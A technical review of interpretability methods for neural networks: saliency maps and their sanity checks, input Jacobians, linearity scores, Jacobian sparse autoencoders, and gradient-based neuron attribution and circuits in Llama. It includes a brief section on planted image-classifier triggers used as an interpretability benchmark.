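Saliency maps of a classifier's output cannot replace maps of its individual neurons. Bau describes occlusion experiments by Zeiler and Fergus (2014), who moved a grey square across photographs and recorded both the class score and the responses of individual neurons. In their examples, the neurons' responses seem unrelated to the regions that the class score depended on.

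### Body neurons that respond to objects

A neuron can look polysemantic only because the labels are too coarse. Some regions of the monkey visual cortex respond mainly to bodies, but certain objects also activate them. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) used saliency maps to investigate whether those objects contain shapes that also occur in bodies.

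They recorded from two macaques with probes that picked up several nearby neurons on each channel, so each of their "neurons" is a small group of cells. First they showed the monkeys 475 images of a computer-generated macaque in various poses. For each channel, they fitted a model that predicts its response as a weighted sum of features from a pretrained ResNet-50. The fitting procedure favoured setting most weights to zero.

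They then used the models to choose test images from 6,857 pictures of objects, including those with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each channel. Because the models were trained only on bodies, they could predict responses to objects only if some of the same visual features affected responses to both.

To find the shared features, Lappe and colleagues paired an object that strongly activated a channel with a similar image of a body. Let o_i and b_i be the activations of network feature i on the object and the body, and let w_i be the feature's weight in the channel's model. The feature's contribution to the similarity of the two images is

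β_i = (o_i w_i)(b_i w_i) / (‖o ⊙ w‖ ‖b ⊙ w‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The sum of all the β_i is the overall similarity. A feature contributes a lot only if it is active in both images and has a large weight.

Suppose three features have weights 2, 1 and 0. Their activations are 1, 2 and 3 on the body and 1, 0 and 5 on the object. The third feature is the most active in both images but has no effect on the channel, and the second is absent from the object. Only the first contributes to β, which is 0.71.

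The next step was to compute the gradient of every feature with respect to the pixels of each image, smooth it and rescale it to length 1. The final map for an image is the sum of these gradients weighted by β. Since the map's length cannot exceed the similarity of the two images, an object that shares little with the body gets a faint map.

The models' predictions for objects correlated positively and significantly with the recorded responses in 93.7% of channels in the posterior region and 95.3% in the anterior one. This is good evidence that bodies and objects activate these neurons partly through the same features, although a significant correlation can be weak. Testing each channel on objects with extreme predicted responses may also have made a correlation easier to detect.

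The highlighted parts of objects often resembled limbs, tails, heads or torsos. For example, long structures shared features with arms and shoulders. Some channels responded to stubby objects, and the matching images showed a crouching macaque. Lappe and colleagues also found one object that resembled a leg in one channel's map and a torso in another's. "Body" would therefore be a poor description of many of these channels, and a particular shape might be a better one.

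These pictures are favorable examples. They come from channels whose models predicted responses to objects with a correlation above 0.4, and for each channel Lappe and colleagues chose the most similar object-body pair from its top 5 objects and top 15 bodies. Some objects that strongly activated a channel shared no visible features with its preferred bodies. The neurons may respond to something that the macaque images lacked, or the model may have missed part of what drives them.

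The maps also explain the fitted models rather than the neurons. Lappe and colleagues suggest showing the highlighted fragments to the monkeys, which would test whether those fragments alone make the neurons respond.

### Maps of randomised networks

A saliency map can look convincing and still reveal little about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

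Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed even when the weights in every layer were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the map's entries almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The outline remained largely because both methods multiply by the input. For example, the background pixels of an MNIST digit are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights, and the digit stands out in any map.

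All these maps explained class scores. The map of a hidden neuron depends only on the neuron's own input weights and the layers below it, so randomising the layers above could not change it under any saliency method. To apply the test to a hidden neuron, researchers would have to randomise the weights that feed into it.

The causes of failure carry over to single neurons, since multiplying by the input and discarding negative gradients have the same effects whichever neuron one maps. Adebayo and colleagues also cite work by Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) showing that some backpropagation maps "lack neuron discriminativity", meaning that they hardly depend on which neuron one chooses. This fault is even more serious for screening, because unrelated neurons would seem to detect the same thing. Comparing the maps of several neurons on the same input is a quick way to check for it.

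Lappe and colleagues chose the plain gradient because of these findings. They also tried integrated gradients without multiplying by the input, and the pictures were almost indistinguishable from those made with the plain gradient.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, which is correct for the trained network. They therefore built tasks where they knew what a correct map should show. In one task, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph in the trained network and both photographs in a random one.

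So guided backpropagation's maps sometimes do depend on the network. But the evidence consists of example maps, and it does not overturn the finding that the method's maps of ordinary photographs change little after randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass it on their tasks.

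Their objection also matters for hidden neurons. Lappe and colleagues used images of one centred object on a grey background, where a map might trace the object whichever neuron it was computed for. Different channels highlighted different parts of the same object, which makes this less likely.

More recent tests show that the result of a randomisation test can depend on how researchers compare the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), an image classifier's built-in maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale. But their top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce, and their rank correlation was negative.

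This can happen whenever a map is smooth and has no negative values. The maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the three parts in opposite orders. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures change as one minus the absolute correlation, a measure that equals zero for this pair. A test on hidden neurons should therefore also check whether the same parts still rank highest.

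*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, calls passing the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

### Planted triggers

A stricter test is to plant a feature whose location is known. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers to give a chosen wrong label to any picture containing a particular patch. For example, a smiley emoji made a network label the picture "bullfrog". The four patches succeeded 92 to 98% of the time, so there was little doubt that they caused the wrong labels.

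One study applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images containing patches, in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and the patch's true location. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Plain gradients and four other methods beat it on average, but only modestly.

The scoring may underrate gradient maps, which tend to be speckled. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 image. A map that marked one in ten of the patch's pixels and nothing outside it would have a correlation of only 0.30 with the true location, although a person could easily find the patch from it. Occlusion covers whole blocks at a time, so its maps more easily match a solid square. A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence that a map would mislead someone, though losing to an edge detector still counts against a method.

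Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers strongly, so these may be much easier to find than real faults. They also say it is unclear how much a failure on their benchmark should count against a method. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), a contest that followed from their work, describes planted triggers as "a basic sanity check".

Security researchers have had some success with similar maps. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes SentiNet, a defence that uses saliency maps to find suspicious regions, then pastes those regions into other images to see whether they cause the same misclassification. This test catches errors in the maps, so the maps only have to suggest good candidates. According to the survey, such defences work best in combination with others.

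Results also vary with the task. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps on a detector of AI-made images, but notes that several methods have beaten a random baseline on object classification. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that tests that alter the highlighted pixels are sensitive to the size of the altered regions and to what replaces them.

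These experiments also concern the output, and the planted-trigger test is harder to apply to hidden neurons than the randomisation test. A patch that controls the class need not control any particular neuron, so a correct map for a neuron need not highlight the patch. SentiNet's second step is easier to apply, since researchers could paste the highlighted region into unrelated inputs and measure whether the neuron activates.

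### From pictures to a ranking

Even a trustworthy saliency map covers only one input, whereas a screen needs one number for each neuron. Mapping 20 inputs for every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would produce about 9.2 million maps, and someone would still have to decide whether each neuron's 20 maps shared a feature.

One shortcut is to score a neuron by how similar its maps are to one another. In the example network, gradient-times-input maps for different activating inputs have an average cosine similarity of 1 for A and 0.47 for OR. AND has only one activating input, so it gets no score.

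Comparing saliency maps pixel by pixel would work worse for photographs. A perfect curve detector would score low because it highlights different pixels whenever the curve moves, while a neuron that responded to anything in the centre of the image would score well.

Lappe and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing network features instead of pixels, but their similarity score applies to one pair of images and requires a preferred category for each neuron. Pooling the gradients over many inputs gives a number for every neuron but no longer shows which part of each input mattered. Saliency maps are therefore more useful for checking a short list of neurons than for deciding which neurons to put on it.

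## Input Jacobians and the linearity score

A saliency map shows the gradient of one neuron on one input. The input Jacobian collects the gradients of all the neurons in a layer into a matrix. If the neurons have activations h1, h2, … and the input has parts x1, x2, …, the entry in row i and column j is

J_ij = ∂h_i / ∂x_j

Row i of the Jacobian is the gradient of neuron i, so the earlier table of gradients contains the example network's Jacobian for each of its four inputs.

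The input in question can be the layer's own input or the network's. With respect to the layer's own input, the row for neuron i is

σ′(z_i) × w_i

where w_i is the neuron's weight vector, z_i is its weighted sum plus bias and σ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the row is either the weight vector or all zeros. It adds almost nothing to what the weights already show. Llama's gated neurons are a partial exception, because their rows mix two weight vectors in proportions that depend on the input.

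The Jacobian with respect to the network's input is a product of such matrices, one per layer, and it can change a great deal from one input to the next. For example, the neuron Count = ReLU(OR − AND) has fixed weights, but its row of the Jacobian with respect to x1 and x2 is (2, 2) when only feature A is present and (0, 0) when both features are present. A language model's input is a list of discrete tokens, so researchers differentiate with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens.

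### Summaries of many Jacobians

Since every input has its own Jacobian, a screen has to summarise them. Common summaries include:

- The mean of each entry gives the average sensitivity to one part of the input. Positive and negative values can cancel, so a derivative that is 2 on half the inputs and −2 on the rest has a mean of zero.
- The variance or standard deviation of each entry shows how much the sensitivity changes between inputs. It is zero for an exactly linear neuron.
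- Sparsity describes how few entries in a row are far from zero, and so how few parts of the input the neuron depends on.
- Singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches small changes in the input along a set of perpendicular directions.

With both features present, the example network's Jacobian has singular values of 4.47 and 2. The layer responds most strongly when x1 and x2 rise together, and less when one rises and the other falls. These values describe the whole layer, whereas a single neuron's row of the Jacobian has only one non-zero singular value, equal to the row's Euclidean length.

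*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes the singular values of a "detached" Jacobian for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, among others. This Jacobian treats some of the network's nonlinear factors as constants for a given input. Many of the directions with the largest singular values corresponded to concepts related to the most likely next token. Each of these directions combines many coordinates, so the result does not identify individual neurons.

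### A nearly linear encoder

A mean Jacobian is easiest to interpret when the individual Jacobians barely differ. Frohnert, Koridon and Polla (2025) found such a case in *Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States*. They trained autoencoders on the Fermi-Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons on a chain of sites. The input had three numbers for each site: the electron density, how often two electrons occupy the site together, and a measure of hopping to the next site. For six sites, the encoder compressed these 18 numbers into five.

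Frohnert and colleagues computed the encoder's Jacobian on 10,000 inputs. The standard deviations of its entries added up to about 16% of the sum of their absolute means, compared with 91% in the example network. They concluded that the encoder applies nearly the same linear map to all their data, so its mean Jacobian can be read almost like a weight matrix. The entries for density and double occupancy were much larger than those for hopping.

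To compare chains of different lengths, they divided the Jacobian into one block for each kind of measurement f and calculated

share of f = ‖J_f‖ / (sum of ‖J_g‖ over all kinds g)

where ‖J_f‖ is the square root of the sum of the block's squared entries, known as the Frobenius norm. Squaring prevents positive and negative entries from cancelling. Density and double occupancy had the largest shares at every chain length, on average over three separately trained models.

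These shares rank the encoder's inputs, and the Jacobian's rows correspond to the five compressed coordinates, so neither ranks hidden neurons. The network still needed its nonlinear layers even though the encoder was nearly linear. When Frohnert and colleagues replaced the nonlinear layers in both the encoder and the decoder with linear ones, the reconstruction error was about 100 times larger, though the decoder may account for much of this increase. The data came from one narrow family of physical systems. In a network for photographs or text, the Jacobian may vary too much between inputs for its average to be representative.

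### A neuron score from one input

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, avoids averaging by approximating the network as linear around a single input. The method comes from control engineering. Small changes in the input x, the hidden activations h and the output y satisfy

δh ≈ B δx and δy ≈ C δh

B is the Jacobian of all the hidden neurons with respect to the input, and C is the Jacobian of the output with respect to those neurons. A neuron's controllability is the squared length of its row in B, and its observability is the squared length of its column in C.

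Moon then computes the matrix M = (BBᵀ)(CᵀC) and finds its eigenvectors, the directions that M rescales without turning. If v_k is an eigenvector of length 1 and λ_k is the factor by which M rescales it, then

importance of neuron j = Σ √λ_k × (entry j of v_k)²

where the sum runs over the eigenvectors with non-zero λ_k. Moon's first illustration is a network with one input and two hidden layers of two neurons each. At an input of 0.5, the scores are:

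| Neuron | Controllability | Observability | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1, first | 0.548 | 0 | 0.191 |
| Layer 1, second | 0.056 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.215 | 0.474 | 0.075 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.005 | 0.192 | 0.002 |

The neuron with the highest importance has zero observability because C contains only direct connections to the output. Every neuron before the last hidden layer therefore has zero observability, even if it affects the output through later neurons. Observability does not affect the ranking in this network. With a single input, the only eigenvector that contributes points along B, so each neuron's importance is its controllability multiplied by the same constant, about 0.35.

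The scores also depend on the chosen input. Moon changed the input to a second network, which has two inputs and six hidden neurons, from (0.3, −0.2) to (−2, −2), where many neurons are nearly off. Controllability fell by a factor of roughly three to five, and the largest √λ_k fell from 0.198 to 0.060. In the example network, OR has a controllability of 8 when either feature is present and 0 when neither is. Moon presents the method as a starting point for other researchers. The two toy networks illustrate the calculation, but without ablations they do not show that the score identifies important neurons, let alone interpretable ones.

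### The linearity score

Near-linearity made the encoder's Jacobian easy to summarise. Clancy guessed that it also marks the neurons that represent features. His linearity score is the R² of a regression of a neuron's output on its inputs:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors / variance of the activation)

For neuron OR, the best linear prediction is 1.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.25. It is wrong by 0.25 on every input, which gives an error variance of 0.0625. OR's activation has a variance of 1.1875, so its R² is 0.95. The best prediction for AND is 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.25, and its errors are the same size. But AND's activation has a variance of only 0.1875, so its R² is 0.67.

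| Neuron | R² | Mean Jacobian | Relative variability of the Jacobian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | (1, 0) | 100% |
| AND | 0.67 | (0.5, 0.5) | 173% |
| OR | 0.95 | (1.5, 1.5) | 58% |
| B | 1 | (0, 1) | 100% |

The last column shows the ratio that Frohnert and colleagues used, computed for each neuron's row. The mean Jacobians match the regression coefficients because each ReLU in this network switches on exactly halfway between two possible inputs. They also match whenever the inputs are normally distributed, but can differ for other distributions.

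The polysemantic OR neuron has the least variable Jacobian of all the neurons and a higher R² than AND, a clean detector. Clancy's rule for neurons that merely pass information along makes the result worse because it excludes A and B. With an R² cut-off of 0.9, his procedure would select only OR.

Even A and B score perfectly only because we coded the features as binary. Any function of one binary input is linear, because a straight line can pass through any two points. If the features instead vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, R² falls to 0.80 for A and B and to 0.31 for AND. It rises to 0.98 for OR, the polysemantic neuron, which then scores higher than all three clean detectors.

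OR scores so high because it is usually on. A ReLU neuron is exactly linear across the inputs that activate it, so the score largely measures how often the neuron fires. If a neuron's inputs are normally distributed, its R² depends only on that frequency. It is 0.05 for a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs, 0.73 for one that fires on half of them and 0.998 for one that fires on 99%.

The variability of the Jacobian has the same problem. If a ReLU neuron fires on a share p of inputs, its Jacobian with respect to the layer's input has a relative variability of √((1 − p)/p). For p = 1%, this is 995%, regardless of what the neuron detects. Like output entropy, both measures mostly reflect firing frequency, so screening with either one would reject a clean detector of a rare feature.

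Regression also needs a baseline when a neuron has many inputs. A neuron in the smallest GPT-2 has 768, so researchers who fit a regression to 1,000 tokens should expect an R² of about 0.77 even if the activation is unrelated to those inputs. They need to measure R² on text they did not use for fitting.

### Evidence on near-linear neurons

There seems to be no published test of whether near-linear neurons are more interpretable than others. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, where they tested sensitivity to the input. As a proxy for interpretability, they measured how similar each unit's five most activating images look to one another, using units from an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

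In one test, Klindt and colleagues studied directions they had found by clustering the layer's activations. The more interpretable directions tended to have smaller input gradients at their preferred images, but the rank correlation was only −0.18. They also tested individual neurons by adding noise to the images, and found a similarly weak tendency for interpretable neurons to be more stable.

Low sensitivity is different from linearity, however. A linear unit has the same gradient on every input, whatever its size. In this experiment, the gradients were generally much shorter at a direction's own preferred images than at those of other directions, so the units were not linear. Their scores also measured distance from the centre of a cluster, which is a nonlinear calculation. The results therefore do not really support Clancy's guess.

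Theory also gives a reason to expect good detectors to be nonlinear. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes a monosemantic neuron with a negative bias, which stays inactive until its feature is clearly present. As in the pentagon example, the bias removes weak signals that are probably interference from other features, whereas a linear neuron would pass them on.

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) links linearity to monosemanticity by noting that linear models have no superposition. But this is a property of whole networks, and it gives no reason to study individual neurons in a purely linear layer, because such a layer has no privileged basis.

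A layer can also be nearly linear when its neurons are not. Suppose an MLP block contains the neurons ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and subtracts the second from the first. If z is normally distributed around zero, a linear fit to each neuron has an R² of 0.73, but the block's output is exactly z. According to *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), replacing the MLP block with a fitted linear map raises perplexity by less than 3% in 70% of GPT-2 Medium's layers.

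In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) fitted a linear map to each MLP block of the smallest GPT-2 and compared how often individual neurons fired on the 25% of tokens where the block was closest to linear and the 5% where it was furthest from linear. In the last layer, seven neurons fired on 75 to 99% of the nearly linear tokens but only 16 to 26% of the most nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123 showed the opposite pattern, firing on 0.4% of the nearly linear tokens and 80.7% of the most nonlinear ones.

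Balogh labelled three of the seven neurons "general punctuation", "subordinate clauses" and "content words", based on the tokens that activated them most. The other four are labelled only "default-ON", and neuron 2123 is an "exception handler". These labels give little sign that neurons active in the linear regime are easier to describe, but they are weak evidence either way. Balogh did not validate them, and a neuron that fires when its layer is nearly linear is not necessarily nearly linear itself.

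Clancy's more promising suggestion was that a neuron's output might be close to a linear combination of features. A curve detector is a poor linear function of pixels because the curve can move, but it could be a good linear function of "curve present". *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. When used to simulate neurons, these descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier kinds. A good fit shows that the description is accurate, but its concepts may be unrelated. For example, "1.5 × A + 1.5 × B − 0.25" accurately describes a polysemantic neuron that computes OR.

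### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Jacobians can also guide training. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained pairs of SAEs, one on the input of an MLP block and one on its output. They wanted each output feature to depend on only a few input features, so that a person could follow the computation between them. For each token, they took the Jacobian of the output features with respect to the input features and penalised its entries:

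loss = reconstruction errors of both SAEs + (λ / k²) Σ |J_ij|

Here k is the number of features active at once in each SAE, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With about 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian would have around a billion entries per token. But inactive features contribute only zeros, so with k = 32 just 1,024 entries remain.

In the Pythia models, the penalty made the Jacobians much sparser with only a slight loss in reconstruction quality. The Jacobians were also much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that their sparsity reflects something the network learned. By contrast, Farnik and colleagues note that in earlier work, ordinary SAEs got similar automatic interpretability scores on random and trained models.

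A zero in a Jacobian shows only that a small change has no effect, and a larger change might still have one. Farnik and colleagues checked for this by varying one input feature while holding the others fixed. Of 10,000 relationships between an input feature and an output feature, 88% were linear, 10% were flat up to a threshold and linear beyond it, and 2% were neither. In the 410-million-parameter model, they also lowered an input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5). The Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change in the output feature almost exactly in 97.7% of pairs. Most failures seem to occur when the change crosses a threshold and switches the output feature off.

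These experiments also give some indirect evidence about Clancy's guess. The penalised SAEs had noticeably more linear relationships than ordinary SAEs, but their features scored about the same for interpretability. The evidence is indirect because it concerns pairs of SAE features, whereas a neuron's R² measures its response to all its inputs varying together. The method also handles only one MLP block at a time, and the first version does not support the gated blocks used in most recent language models.

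### Average Jacobians and the J-space

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a method that uses Jacobians from a middle layer to the model's final layer. The method averages these Jacobians over 1,000 prompts and many token positions, including the effects on later tokens, then multiplies the average by the matrix that converts final-layer vectors into token scores. This gives one direction in the residual stream for each vocabulary token. Moving the activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions with non-negative weights.

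Frohnert and colleagues could average their Jacobians because they were nearly constant. Here, averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one prompt and keep the model's general tendency to mention a concept. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the method showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. When the J-space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

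The method misses concepts that need more than one token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Each direction combines many coordinates of the residual stream and is defined by its effect on the output, so the method also does not screen neurons.

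## Attributing a model's output to its neurons

Saliency maps and input Jacobians trace a neuron's activation back to the input. Researchers can also estimate how much each neuron contributes to the model's output. Ablation measures this directly, but ablating every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B separately takes 458,752 runs for a single prompt. Gradients estimate the contributions of all the neurons at once.

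### From ablation to integrated gradients

Let y be an output, such as the model's score for "are" as the next word, and let h be a neuron's activation. If y were a straight-line function of h, moving h to a baseline value h′ would lower y by the slope times the distance moved. This gives the simplest attribution score, activation times gradient:

attribution = (h − h′) × ∂y/∂h

The baseline h′ is usually zero or the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt. One forward pass computes every activation, and one backward pass computes every derivative.

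The score misleads when the output is saturated. Suppose the example network has the output

y = h / √(1 + h²)

where h is the activation of neuron OR. This imitates the normalisation step in a language model, which divides activations by their overall size. As h grows, y rises quickly and then levels off just below 1. OR's activation is 1 when one feature is present and 3 when both are, and the table gives its attribution in each case with a baseline of zero.

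| Method | OR = 1 | OR = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation (actual fall in y) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| RelP | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Ablating OR does more damage when its activation is 3, but activation times gradient gives it a much lower score there because the curve is almost flat.

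Integrated gradients, applied here to a neuron instead of the input, uses the average slope along the path from the baseline:

attribution = (h − h′) × ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h at h′ + α(h − h′)) dα

If only one neuron changes, the average slope times the distance is the total change in y, so the exact score equals the effect of ablation. Software approximates the integral with a few steps, and with 10 steps the score for OR = 3 is 0.80 instead of 0.95.

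Integrated gradients saves time only if many neurons move along the path together, since each step then needs a single backward pass for all of them. The scores of neurons in one layer then add up to the total change in the output, and redundant neurons share the score for their combined effect. If two identical neurons each supply half of h = 3, ablating either one lowers y by only 0.12, but integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.47.

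Researchers disagree about what to vary when attributing a model's output to its neurons. Arora and colleagues list several versions. Some change the neurons' activations directly, while others change the model's input and measure how the activations respond. These versions can give the same neuron different scores.

### Freezing the nonlinearities

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs no path. It runs the model normally but changes how the backward pass treats the nonlinear operations. In Llama, the rules are:

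- In a normalisation step, treat the divisor as a constant.
- In the smooth nonlinearity SiLU, which multiplies z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1, treat σ(z) as a constant.
- In attention, treat the weights that determine how much each token takes from the others as constants.
- Where two activations multiply each other, halve the gradient.

The attribution is again the distance from the baseline times the gradient. In the example, RelP holds √(1 + h²) fixed at 3.16, its value at h = 3. The slope is then 0.316, and the attribution is 0.95.

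The last rule prevents double counting. If a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, activation times gradient gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives each factor a score of 3, for a total of 6. Arora and colleagues prove that with these rules the attributions add up correctly from layer to layer, as they do with integrated gradients.

The proof uses Llama's MLP blocks, whose formulas have no biases. A bias can absorb the attribution. For example, the output OR − ReLU(OR − 1) rises to 1 as OR increases, then stays there. When OR is 3, ablating it lowers the output from 1 to 0, but RelP gives it a score of zero because the two terms cancel and only the constant remains. Freezing a ReLU leaves its slope unchanged, so RelP does no better here than the plain gradient. Exact integrated gradients gives the correct score of 1.

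RelP seems to work better than plain gradients on real models. *RelP* (2025) compares both with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt and reruns the model. On 100 prompts in each of eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, RelP's scores tracked the patching results more closely than gradients did, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks.

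However, RelP's advantage may depend on the task and the components. Arora and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. There, RelP and a method based on ordinary gradients both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random choices.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), an early and influential use of integrated gradients on neurons, Dai and colleagues looked for facts in BERT's neurons. They gave the model factual statements with the answer left blank, gradually changed a neuron's activation from zero to its original value, and added up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. Neurons that scored above a threshold became candidate "knowledge neurons". According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), Dai and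 colleagues then kept only the candidates shared by a certain percentage of the prompts.

The search rested on the hypothesis that MLP blocks work as key-value memories. A neuron's input weights would detect a pattern (the key), and its output weights would supply the associated information (the value). *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) challenged this interpretation.

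A high attribution score cannot settle the dispute. A neuron that raises the probability of "Paris" whenever a text mentions France would score well on a prompt about the capital of France, even though it doesn't represent which city is the capital. A filter that rewords the prompt wouldn't remove it either. To rule it out, researchers would need prompts that mention France but have a different answer. Negative examples cause the same difficulty for sparse probes.

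### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford University used attribution to find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, where a circuit is a small set of neurons that together account for a behaviour. In their main task, the model had to match a verb to its subject. It should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and "has" to "have" after "The secretary near the cars". The task has four sentence templates, some of which put a phrase or clause between subject and verb. For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the resulting circuit.

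They built circuits by taking the neurons with the highest scores. If the same neuron mattered at two token positions, it counted twice. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of all the neurons outside it with their averages over a dataset, a procedure called mean ablation. If m is the average difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms, then

faithfulness = [m(only the circuit intact) − m(none intact)] / [m(whole model) − m(none intact)]

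completeness = [m(only the circuit ablated) − m(none intact)] / [m(whole model) − m(none intact)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with every neuron ablated. If a circuit alone gives 4.6 and the model without it gives 1.2, its faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.05.

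Earlier studies of circuits often used the output of the MLP block, after the last weight matrix (the down-projection) has mixed the neurons' activations together. Arora and colleagues instead scored the activations before this step and, with integrated gradients in both cases, needed circuits about a hundredth of the size. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity gives the neurons a privileged basis, which the mixed outputs lack. The scores of individual neurons also had a wider spread, with more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for more of the behaviour.

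Switching from integrated gradients to RelP made the circuits even smaller. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect. RelP needed one backward pass per example, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

These circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept working during the tests. About 200 neurons need their actual activations for the task and the other MLP neurons can stay at their averages, but this does not show that the 200 could do the task without the rest of the model.

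Pairs of matching sentences are hard to construct for most behaviours, so Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment using only the original sentences to score the neurons, with a baseline of zero. Neuron circuits were still much smaller than the alternatives, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. The findings also held when they set ablated neurons to zero instead of to their averages.

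### Neurons compared with SAE features

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed this gap. It helped neurons considerably, features from SAEs trained on MLP outputs only slightly, and features from SAEs trained on the residual stream not at all. The SAEs came from an existing collection for Llama and had eight times as many features as input coordinates.

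The SAE circuits could also include the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reproduce. Including the error helps the circuits match the model, but nobody can describe it as a feature. Neurons require no extra training and have no such error. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers proposing new kinds of learned features should compare them with neurons first.

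They found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 2. In the 2-billion-parameter model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. The neuron circuits were close in size to SAE circuits, whether the SAEs had 16,000 or 65,000 features. Results for the 9-billion-parameter model were consistent with this, using SAEs with 16,000 features.

This is good evidence that neurons are a reasonable starting point for studying a particular behaviour. But the comparison measured only how many units each circuit needed on a simple grammar task with templated sentences. A circuit of 200 features would still be more useful than one of 200 neurons if people could describe the features more accurately.

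### From Dallas to Austin

To study a more complicated behaviour, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model may first identify the state and then its capital. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons on the Dallas question whose attributions were each at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens.

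Arora and colleagues chose 23 of these neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". They multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

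They also varied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, across all 50 questions. Its description was "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Changing its activation alone could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state in most of the examples.

The single-neuron result is stronger because it covers many questions. The group results come from one prompt, and Arora and colleagues chose one multiplier to display for each group. Steering random groups of the other 234 neurons would show whether the meaningful descriptions helped identify groups with distinct roles.

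### An 18-neuron circuit in Pythia

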